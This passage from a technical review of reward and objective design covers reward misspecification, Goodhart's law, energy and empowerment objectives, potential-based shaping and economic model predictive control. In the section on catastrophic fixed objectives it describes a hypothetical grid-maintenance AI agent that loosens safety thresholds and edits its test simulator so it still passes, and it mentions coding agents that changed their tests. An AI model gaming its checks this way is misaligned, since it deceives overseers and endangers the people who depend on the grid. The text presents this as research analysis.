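θ plays the role that w played above, and θ̃ᵢ is the reward that the designer wrote for environment M̃ᵢ.

Ratner and colleagues compared separate reward design with ordinary reward design in two studies, one with 30 people working on grid maps and one with 60 working on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the desired movement and adjusted sliders until the robot reproduced it. The researchers then tested the robot in new environments and measured its regret, which is how much true reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret.

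Follow-up studies with more varied maps found smaller reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, each separate reward was about as hard to write as a joint one, and when each contained only two, both methods were easy. A difficult map makes a reward harder to write but also more informative, because few rewards produce the right route on it, so one that does is more likely to be close to the true reward.

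The participants in these studies could see the correct movement, so the studies tested whether people can find the right weights, not whether they know what they want. Separate rewards would not have kept Alice's robot out of the lava either, because none of her maps contained lava. Ratner and colleagues' planner maximises the average reward over the candidates, so it would not have avoided the lava out of caution.

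Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. In an extension called active inverse reward design, the machine chooses the questions whose answers should narrow down the candidate rewards most, such as which of several rewards the designer prefers on a given map. Asking Alice to choose between lava weights on a map without lava would be useless, because both weights produce the same route. If the map had lava between the robot and the target, one answer could show which weight she wants. But someone has to think of putting lava on the map, or the robot has to recognise that it has met something new and stop to ask.

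*Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers how users' false beliefs about the machine can also lead to misspecified rewards. The vacuum cleaner's designer may have wanted the right thing but not known that the machine could put dust back. Sometimes no single reward produces what the user expects in both the world they imagine and the world the machine models. The paper therefore proposes choosing questions for the user based on the possible causes of the error, instead of only asking for better weights.

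### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward at least works where they tested it. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers suspected that this leads to overfitting, where a reward beats an alternative under one algorithm and its settings but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

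In the very simple test task, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It avoids hunger only while it is eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

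Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. Some rewards did well in one setup and badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated between setups. Designers therefore have more situations to foresee. If an engineer replaces the office controller's learning algorithm, a reward that used to work may stop working, even though the building and the objective are unchanged. A change in dynamics can have the same effect.

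The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they chose. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not carry out the task, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have failed.

One reason was that the experts tended to judge each situation in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. This order is sensible, but if food and water are six steps apart, a round trip involves six steps of hunger and thirst, six of hunger alone, and about ten of eating before the creature is thirsty again. The total is −6 + 3 + 10 = 7 over 22 steps, or about 0.3 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns about 0.5 per step, so the best policy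 under this reward is to stay there and never eat.

Drinking is only useful here as a means to eating, but the reward makes it worthwhile in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a much smaller error of this kind can be enough to cause failure. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives M/20. If M is 100 and the agent waits 1,000 steps between visits to the real goal, pursuing that goal yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal yields 5 per step.

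### Goodhart's law and more capable agents

According to Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this for language models trained on people's judgements:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

The learned reward is r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer is and s is a feature that people's feedback happened to reward, such as a confident tone. With α = 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets 0.74, but a worse answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76. If answers like the second are rare, r will rank most pairs of answers correctly, but a system that searches hard for the highest score will find those rare answers.

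Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents on each flawed reward and evaluated them with a separate true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

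| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health given too little weight | No | – |
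| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk used instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from using average speed as the objective instead of commuting time. A learned policy controlled cars that were joining a motorway, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Suppose 20 cars all drive at 80 km/h if the last one merges. If it stops instead and the other 19 drive at 90 km/h, the average speed rises to 85.5 km/h, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

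Designers could easily have missed this problem in testing. In most of the simulations, the flawed reward and the true one were strongly positively correlated, even when training on the flawed reward reduced the true one. Only the motorway case had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls in true reward phase transitions and warn that they are hard to predict from trends in smaller agents. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

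Four of the nine flaws did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for instance, more capable agents shot less to avoid the penalty, but they survived longer and scored more points. This result also depends on how one measures capability, since giving smooth movement too little weight did reduce the true reward when the researchers trained an agent for longer.

The count of five harmful flaws also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits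 saved. A patient who cared mainly about their health would have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that a trained system always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, because the written objective is imperfect, the training data are finite, the network can't represent every function, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on how far developers optimise them, since nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will turn this gap into a serious failure. Their argument establishes that some gap will exist, but much less about its size or the harm it will do. Pan and colleagues' four harmless flaws show that an imperfect objective can still work with considerably more capable agents, at least in simulations of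 this size.

### When could a fixed objective be catastrophic?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how bad the outcome could be when the agent is extremely capable. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. The true reward r* gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy that maximises expected r̂.

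Two baselines are used to define a catastrophe. V₀ is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. V̄ is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward function chosen without that information. The two can differ greatly, since a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, while a superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the optimisation that defines V̄.

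The main theorem says how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

The quantity p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It grows without limit as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero.

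The 1/p appears because any safe outcome the designer describes may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer needs to describe about 1/p of them on average. Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The formula can also give much smaller numbers. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have much more extreme values in mind, but they argue for those values informally, so the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective would be impossibly long.

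A second result is more encouraging. If the uninformed policies are not all equally good, then however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy does better than V₀ in expectation, provided that optimisation is limited enough to keep the agent close to those policies. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the agent works, but their theorems do not cover this.

An ordinary industrial controller fails to meet several of the theorem's assumptions. Take the office heater:

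- The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An office at 20.9 °C is almost exactly as comfortable as one at 21 °C, so a few measurements tell the engineer about the whole range. An extended version of the theorem lets groups of similar outcomes share a score, but still allows nothing to be learned about one group from another.
- Any particular outcome has to be hard to bring about. The heater can hold most temperatures in its range whenever the controller wants, so p is close to 1 and the multiplier almost disappears.
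- V̄ has to be far below V₀. Fully optimising a random objective could at worst leave the heater off or run it at full power, and an untrained controller might do the same. This can still burst the pipes in January, but competence adds little to the danger.
- The designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. The office engineer can change the formula whenever someone complains, and can add constraints.

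None of these differences comes from the objective being narrow. Marklund and colleagues explicitly include rewards derived from a constitution, a written list of principles for judging an AI system's behaviour. Once someone has turned the principles into a fixed score for outcomes, the theorem applies to that score as it does to any other proxy.

A system is not necessarily bounded because it works in industry. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely, and then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. They compare this example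 to recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests meant to check their work. The agent has far more options than the grid's individual controllers because it can rewrite their software, even though each controller may have as few options as the office heater.

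## Can one general quantity serve as the objective?

A narrow objective often fails because its designer left out a requirement. One response is to score the controller on a single quantity that almost any system has, such as the energy it uses or the range of futures open to it. Such a quantity applies as broadly as a verbal principle like "do not harm others" but already has a formula.

"Minimise energy" also shows how a general objective can fail. An office heater uses the least energy when it is off, and a walking robot uses the least when it stands still. The designer has to add something before the controller does anything useful, so the issue is how much they have to add and what the general quantity still contributes.

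### Energy and the gaits of legged robots

Horses walk, trot or gallop depending on their speed, and biologists have explained the changes by the energy each gait uses. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether similar gaits would appear in a four-legged robot if nobody programmed them. Their reward at each step was

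r = −20|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04P + 20v\*

Here v is the forward speed, v\* is the target speed, and P is the mechanical power of the robot's 12 motors, calculated as torque times joint velocity. The last term is a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

A robot that stands still without using power scores −20v\* + 20v\* = 0. One that trots at the target speed of 0.9 m/s scores 18 − 0.04P. The trained trot used 41.2 units of energy per metre in simulation. If these are joules, P was about 40 W and the energy penalty only about 1.6. Most of the reward therefore comes from meeting the speed target, and the energy penalty mainly affects which way of reaching that speed scores best.

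Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with the same weights each time. They compared the results with a model predictive controller that used preset gaits and did not directly optimise energy:

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre | Energy per metre with a preset gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
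| 1.5 m/s | bounce, similar to a gallop | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The real robot showed the same gaits without retraining. It also kept walking and trotting normally with a load of 1 kg, although training for these gaits had included loads of only up to 0.5 kg. This can't be attributed to the energy objective alone, because the robot also had a learned module that estimated changes in load and friction from its recent movements.

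Without the energy term, the robots tapped their feet so rapidly that a real robot's motors could have burned out. Even with the energy term and a speed target, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced unstable gaits, so the researchers had to train on slightly uneven ground. When they trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits, they first had it imitate the three separate policies. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports a related problem, that a given weight on energy usually works only for a narrow range of speeds. It addresses this by making the energy term depend on the robot's velocity.

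More recent work separates the parts of the objective more clearly. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground. The reward contained only speed tracking and an energy penalty. Limits on quantities such as motor torque and body tilt were constraints, and exceeding one reduced the reward for that step and later ones. The robot also received a map of the height of the ground around it. The researchers then removed these parts one at a time:

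| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps beyond a hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| No hardware limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53% |
| No map of the ground | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |
| Conventional reward with gait preferences | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13% |

Higher terrain levels are more difficult to cross. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance it travels, measured here on flat ground. The last column refers to whichever limit and joint had the most violations.

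The version without hardware limits had a reward that penalised energy, yet it used more energy than the version with no energy penalty. Kordos and colleagues say that the version without hardware limits learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator.

The energy penalty had a benefit that the simulated terrain levels do not show. Without it, the robot bounded, with all its feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which made it sensitive to small timing errors. On a real course with two platforms and a ramp, this version failed all five attempts, while the full version trotted and succeeded in four.

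The full version, however, also trotted at every speed, with none of the gait changes that Fu and colleagues had found. Kordos and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they penalised energy per second, not per metre. At a steady speed, energy per metre is power divided by speed, so at 0.375 m/s a per-metre penalty with the same weight would be about 2.7 times as large. The aim of minimising energy also leaves open how to measure power, and the two groups did so differently. If a joint absorbs 5 W while braking, Fu and colleagues subtract 5 W from the total, while Kordos and colleagues add 5 W. Neither formula includes the electricity that a motor uses to hold a leg still, since a joint that does not move does no mechanical work.

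A designer can also limit energy use instead of minimising it. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid robot to follow speed commands while keeping its energy use below a threshold, which they adjusted step by step. They report that the robot used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A threshold is easier to choose than a weight because it has a physical meaning, but the designer still has to choose it. Huang and colleagues also added a constraint based on a reference motion, so energy alone did not determine how the robot walked.

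### Physical laws as rewards

Physicists often describe a system by a functional, a formula that assigns a single number to a whole curve or shape. Peng and Zhu (2026), in *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such functionals as rewards. Their agent starts with a rough solution to a physics problem, such as a straight line, and repeatedly makes small changes to it. If J is the value of the functional, the reward for each change is

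r = sign(J before − J after)

which is +1 if the change lowers J and −1 if it raises J. The agent adjusts a simulated solution and does not control a physical machine.

In the first problem, the agent looks for the curve along which an object slides from one point to another in the shortest time, so J is the travel time. In the second, it predicts how a square elastic plate, clamped at its edges, bends under a load, and J is the plate's potential energy. The third is a standard problem in quantum mechanics, where J is again an energy.

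Agents trained on a single case were accurate only close to that case. Peng and Zhu then alternated between two or three similar cases during training, and the agents became accurate over a range wider than the single-case ranges put together. For the plate, they trained three agents, each on three similar cases, and tested them on much more distant ones:

| What varied | One of the training cases | Distant cases with accurate results |
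|---|---|---|
| Load | 5 × 10⁻⁵ MPa | 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 18 × 10⁻⁵ MPa |
| Side length | 140 mm | 100 and 220 mm |
| Orientation | 40° | 12° and 78° |

Peng and Zhu counted a result as accurate if its R² against a conventional engineering simulation was at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The distant cases in the table scored between 0.91 and 0.94.

The wider range came from the training cases, since the reward was the same whether the agents trained on one case or three. The agents also received the load, size and orientation as inputs, which they needed to tell the cases apart. The general objective gave the agents a correct score in every new situation, but they still had to learn how to act there.

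The plate problem is also an unusually good fit for this kind of objective. A plate at rest under a steady load settles where its potential energy is at a minimum, so physics supplies the right objective for predicting its shape. A controller, however, usually has to bring about something that would not happen by itself. An unheated office in winter cools towards the outdoor temperature, and no physical law makes 21 °C the right temperature. The sliding problem already contains a human preference, because an object on a slow curve follows the laws of physics just as well as one on the fastest curve.

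Using only the sign of the change creates another problem, because the agent can earn reward without any net improvement. Suppose that one change makes the travel time 0.5 seconds longer, and five more each make it 0.1 seconds shorter. The curve is back where it started, but the total reward is −1 + 5 = 4, ignoring discounting. This is much like the vacuum cleaner that tips out dust to collect it again. Peng and Zhu limit the problem by taking the best solution the agent finds along the way. Rewarding the actual change in J would give the loop a total of zero, and they use a reward of this kind in their theoretical analysis.

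### Empowerment

Some things are useful for almost any goal, and being able to reach many different situations is one of them. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. Its definition comes from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through it. Here, the actions are the message, the environment is the channel, and the later state is what arrives at the other end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state s as

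E(s) = maximum over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is a sequence of actions, S is the state at the end of the sequence, and p(A) is a probability distribution over possible sequences. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The difference, H(S) − H(S | A), is how much information the actions give about S, in bits.

Suppose an agent in a corridor on a grid takes one action. It can step left, step right or stay, and its actions always work. The action determines the result, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all three cells are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. On an open floor, the agent can also step forwards or backwards, so it can reach five cells and its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the floor is so slippery that the agent is equally likely to land on any of the five cells whatever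 it does, H(S) and H(S | A) are both 2.32 bits, and its empowerment is zero because it can't choose between the cells.

Du and colleagues had a machine increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. The appeal is that an assistant can clear someone's path without knowing where they want to go. The assistant's reward was

R = R(original) + c × E(human)

where the first term covers any other requirements and c is a weight.

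In one test, four blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal did best when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. The person then always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. With the empowerment assistant, which did not know the goal, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

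In one study, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a simple video game while an assistant shared the controls. Adding empowerment to the assistant's reward raised the share of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The original reward already depended on landing at the right place, so empowerment supplemented a narrow objective rather than replacing it. The researchers tested weights for empowerment from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. When the weight was too high, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, and could prevent landing altogether, because landing reduces the number of places the craft can go next.

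Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate in a game like this, so the assistant used a substitute: it simulated ten random flights and measured how widely their final positions varied. This worked for the spacecraft but not in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains neural networks to estimate "effective empowerment":

E = expected value of I(0) + γ·I(1) + γ²·I(2) + …

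Here I(t) is the information that the person's action at step t carries about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that used the older substitute. The first and last of these assistants were both supposed to empower the cook, so the difference between their scores came from how they estimated empowerment. The paper did not test its method with real people.

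The objective must also specify whose empowerment counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases a user's empowerment can disempower a bystander. Suppose an assistant moves a block, which gives the user five reachable cells instead of three but leaves a bystander with one cell instead of two. The user gains 0.74 bits and the bystander loses 1 bit. If the objective includes only the user, this move counts as an improvement. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's would prevent the move, but would also require a judgement about how much each person's options matter.

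### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of action that grew out of neuroscience. It belongs to a larger theory called the free energy principle, which Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describes as a theory of how systems that stay separate from their environment must behave. An active inference agent has a model of the world and predicts what it will observe under each plan. In the standard formulation, it then chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

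G(π) = −E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P̃(o)]

Here E is the expected value, s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the agent observes, and Q represents the agent's beliefs. The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to compare the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. G is lower for plans from which the agent is likely to learn more. P̃(o) is a probability distribution that represents the designer's preferences, with high values for the observations the designer wants the agent to make.

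For the office, the designer might choose a bell curve centred on 21 °C with standard deviation σ. The preference term for a temperature T is then

−ln P̃(T) = (T − 21)² / 2σ² + constant

If σ² is 0.5, this equals the squared penalty for "hold 21 °C" plus a constant that is the same for every plan. The narrow objective is still there, written as a probability. The controller would still heat an empty building unless the designer made the preferred temperature depend on who is present.

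The information term does save the designer from writing a separate rule for exploration. Suppose the controller assigns a 50% probability to a new air vent working. Opening the vent will cool the office from 21 to 20 °C if it works and do nothing if it does not, so a temperature reading will show whether it works. The expected information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. With σ = 1, the expected discomfort is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the controller opens the vent. With σ = 0.5, the expected discomfort is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it leaves the vent closed. The width of the bell curve, σ, therefore determines how much comfort the controller will give up for information.

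Millidge compared active inference agents with standard reinforcement learning on three simulated control tasks. The active inference agents eventually did better at balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. A standard method did much better at landing a spacecraft, for reasons that remained unclear. Tasks like these come with predefined rewards, and a designer can turn any reward r(o) into preferences by making P̃(o) proportional to exp(r(o)). Expected free energy is therefore very general, but a designer can build a bad reward into it as easily as a good one.

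### What the designer still chooses

In the energy experiments, the speed target expresses the designer's aim, and in active inference the preferred observations do. Empowerment uses neither, but it depends on which variables the designer includes in the state. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also set a lamp to on or off as it moves. If the state includes the lamp, the agent can reach 3 × 2 = 6 states and has 2.58 bits of empowerment. The corridor then scores higher than the open floor, which has no lamp and only 2.32 bits. Including the lamp in the state therefore has the same effect as specifying that it is important.

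An energy term can replace many narrow terms about how a robot should move, but not the term that specifies where it should go or how fast. Supporters of energy-based objectives do not claim otherwise. Kordos and colleagues treat the speed command as a given requirement and argue only against specifying how the robot should move. Their evidence for this is good. When they added preferences for how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground, the terrain level fell from 3.11 to 2.65 and the cost of transport rose from 0.28 to 0.43. They also trained two other four-legged robots in simulation, changing only the hardware limits and scaling the energy weight by mass, and both learned to trot efficiently. Fu and colleagues similarly found that minimising energy reduced foot slip, joint speed and several other quantities that designers often penalise separately.

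The equivalent defence of empowerment is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is the person's effective empowerment, J is the reward they obtain on average, and β describes how reliably they choose better actions. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum average reward that the person can expect, even though the assistant never learns what they want.

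The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states. The second assumption is a prior about human goals, though a much weaker one than assuming a particular goal, and it may be reasonable for an assistant that has no idea what someone wants. But people often want things that limit their later choices. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer options for holidays. An assistant that only maximised the parents' empowerment could work against that decision.

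## Should a controller be scored on the outcome or on the steps towards it?

A designer who wants a robot to reach a door can reward it only for arriving, or also for steps that seem to lead there. Rewarding only the outcome states the aim directly, but a learning robot may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Rewarding the steps gives the robot feedback from the start, but the designer has to know which steps are good, and the robot may collect these rewards without ever reaching the door. Designers of model predictive controllers face a similar choice. They can have the controller follow a temperature or path set in advance, or minimise the running cost directly.

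### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping means giving extra rewards for intermediate steps. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe how it can fail when a robot must balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. If the designer adds a bonus for balancing, the robot may learn to ride in circles, especially if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

Suppose the goal is worth 50 points and is 50 steps away, each upright step earns 1 point, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. After discounting, riding to the goal earns about 70 points (30 for the goal and 40 for staying upright), while riding in circles forever earns 100.

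Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as how promising it looks. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot therefore gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving to a less promising one. With discounting, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to

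[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that Φ is zero once the attempt is over. Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The robot can't change the state it starts in, so the bonuses shift the score of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

For the bicycle, let Φ be 1 while the robot is upright and 0 once it has fallen or reached the goal. Each upright step then earns a bonus of −0.01, and the step that ends the attempt earns −1. The discounted bonuses total −1 whether the robot falls, reaches the goal or circles forever. Reaching the goal now scores about 29, and circling scores −1.

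These bonuses can still speed up learning. Without them, a robot that has never found the goal receives zero reward whatever it does, but with them, its first fall affects its reward immediately. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about future reward that experience can correct.

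Ng and colleagues also showed that any other bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. These guarantees apply to the optimal policy, and training may stop well short of it. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without these guarantees.

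A designer can't encode a real preference with a reward term that doesn't change the best policy. The pavement term in the CARLA driving reward is an undiscounted potential difference, so it sums to zero once the car is back on the road. A designer who objects to pavement driving itself has to penalise every moment of it, and should use potentials only for hints about how to reach the goal.

### Set points and running costs

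In a chemical plant, the outcome that matters is often profit. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe the classical way to pursue it. An upper layer of software calculates the most profitable steady operating point, and a model predictive controller steers the plant to this set point, usually by minimising a quadratic cost. Economic model predictive control instead has the controller directly minimise the running cost ℓ(x, u), such as the electricity bill.

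Rawlings (2022), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, lists several drawbacks of the classical design. The two layers may use inconsistent models. The lower layer also has no information about prices, so it penalises a profitable deviation from the set point like any other error.

The two designs come with different guarantees. In the versions below, every plan must end at the chosen steady state, a feasible plan must exist at the start, and the dynamics and cost must be continuous:

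| | Tracking a set point | Minimising the running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The system settles at the set point | The long-run average cost is no higher than at the best steady state |
| Condition on the cost | It rises with distance from the set point | It has a lower bound |
| What the guarantee leaves open | The cost of getting there | Whether the system settles at all |

The proof of the cost guarantee is short. At any moment, the controller has a plan that ends at the best steady state, where each step costs ℓₛ. One step later, it could follow the rest of this plan and then stay at the steady state for one more step. The new plan it chooses must be at least as good, so

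cost of new plan ≤ cost of old plan − cost just paid + ℓₛ

Adding this up over many steps shows that the average cost paid can exceed ℓₛ only by a margin that shrinks to zero.

The controller may still never settle, because for some systems a cycle is cheaper on average than any steady state. It does settle if the system is strictly dissipative. This means that there is a storage function λ for which

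λ(next state) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓₛ − ρ(x)

where ρ is zero at the best steady state and positive elsewhere. Whenever the controller pays less than ℓₛ, it must be running down a store.

In the office, the store can be heat. Suppose that the building must stay at 20 °C or above and that the cost is energy. When it is 1 °C outdoors, the best steady state is 20 °C, which takes 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 kWh an hour. If the heater supplies u kWh in an hour and the temperature T barely changes, the stored heat changes by

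u − 0.15(T − 1) = (u − 2.85) − 0.15(T − 20)

This satisfies the condition, with ρ equal to 0.15(T − 20). Whenever the controller uses less than 2.85 kWh in an hour, it drains at least as much heat as it saves. It can't keep doing this without breaking the 20 °C limit, so it settles at 20 °C.

The proof that such a controller settles uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. Rawlings adds λ(x) − λ(next state) to the cost of each step. Every plan starts at the current state and ends at the same steady state, so the added terms sum to the same total for every plan and the best plan doesn't change. But the new cost is lowest at the steady state, so the stability argument for tracking applies.

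If electricity is much cheaper at night, a constant temperature may no longer be best, since the controller can heat the building overnight and let it cool during the expensive hours. Rawlings simulates the equivalent problem for cooling, with two chillers, a storage tank and a price that varies over the day. He first calculates the best repeating daily schedule, which cools the building before the peak. A controller that tracked this schedule from a warm start had a cost of 167.43. One that minimised the cost directly, and used the schedule only as the end point of its plans, had a cost of 161.51, which is 3.5% lower. The difference presumably comes from how each controller returned to the schedule.

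Evidence from a real plant is less direct. Since December 2015, a system at Stanford University has optimised the cost of heating and cooling 155 buildings. Rawlings reports that it saved 10% to 15% of operating costs compared with the best team of human operators, but this comparison does not show how it would perform against a tracking controller. Rawlings's design for large groups of buildings also keeps some set points, which the economic layers send to simple controllers below them.

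Unsteady operation can be a problem even when it is cheaper. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings say that it may be acceptable in chemical reactors but undesirable elsewhere, and propose giving up some long-run performance to make the system settle. One method is to constrain long-run averages. In *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control*, Arastou, Wang and Weyer (2026) note that these constraints can make performance considerably worse along the way, or leave the controller with no feasible plan.

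In water networks, a set point can be arbitrary, because many tank levels may be equally cheap to maintain if the cost depends only on pumping. Arastou and colleagues prove that, under strict dissipativity, their controller converges to the set of cheapest steady states without anyone choosing one in advance. An operator who prefers a particular level can modify the cost so that the system settles there, with a slight loss of performance.

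These results assume that the controller's model is correct. Faulwasser and colleagues exclude any mismatch between model and plant throughout their survey, and Rawlings lists robustness to model errors as an open question for economic control.

### Racing a drone without a planned path

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their drone had to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. They compared three objectives:

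- Trajectory tracking begins with hours of computation to find the fastest flight, including where the drone should be at each moment. A model predictive controller then minimises a quadratic penalty for departing from this plan.
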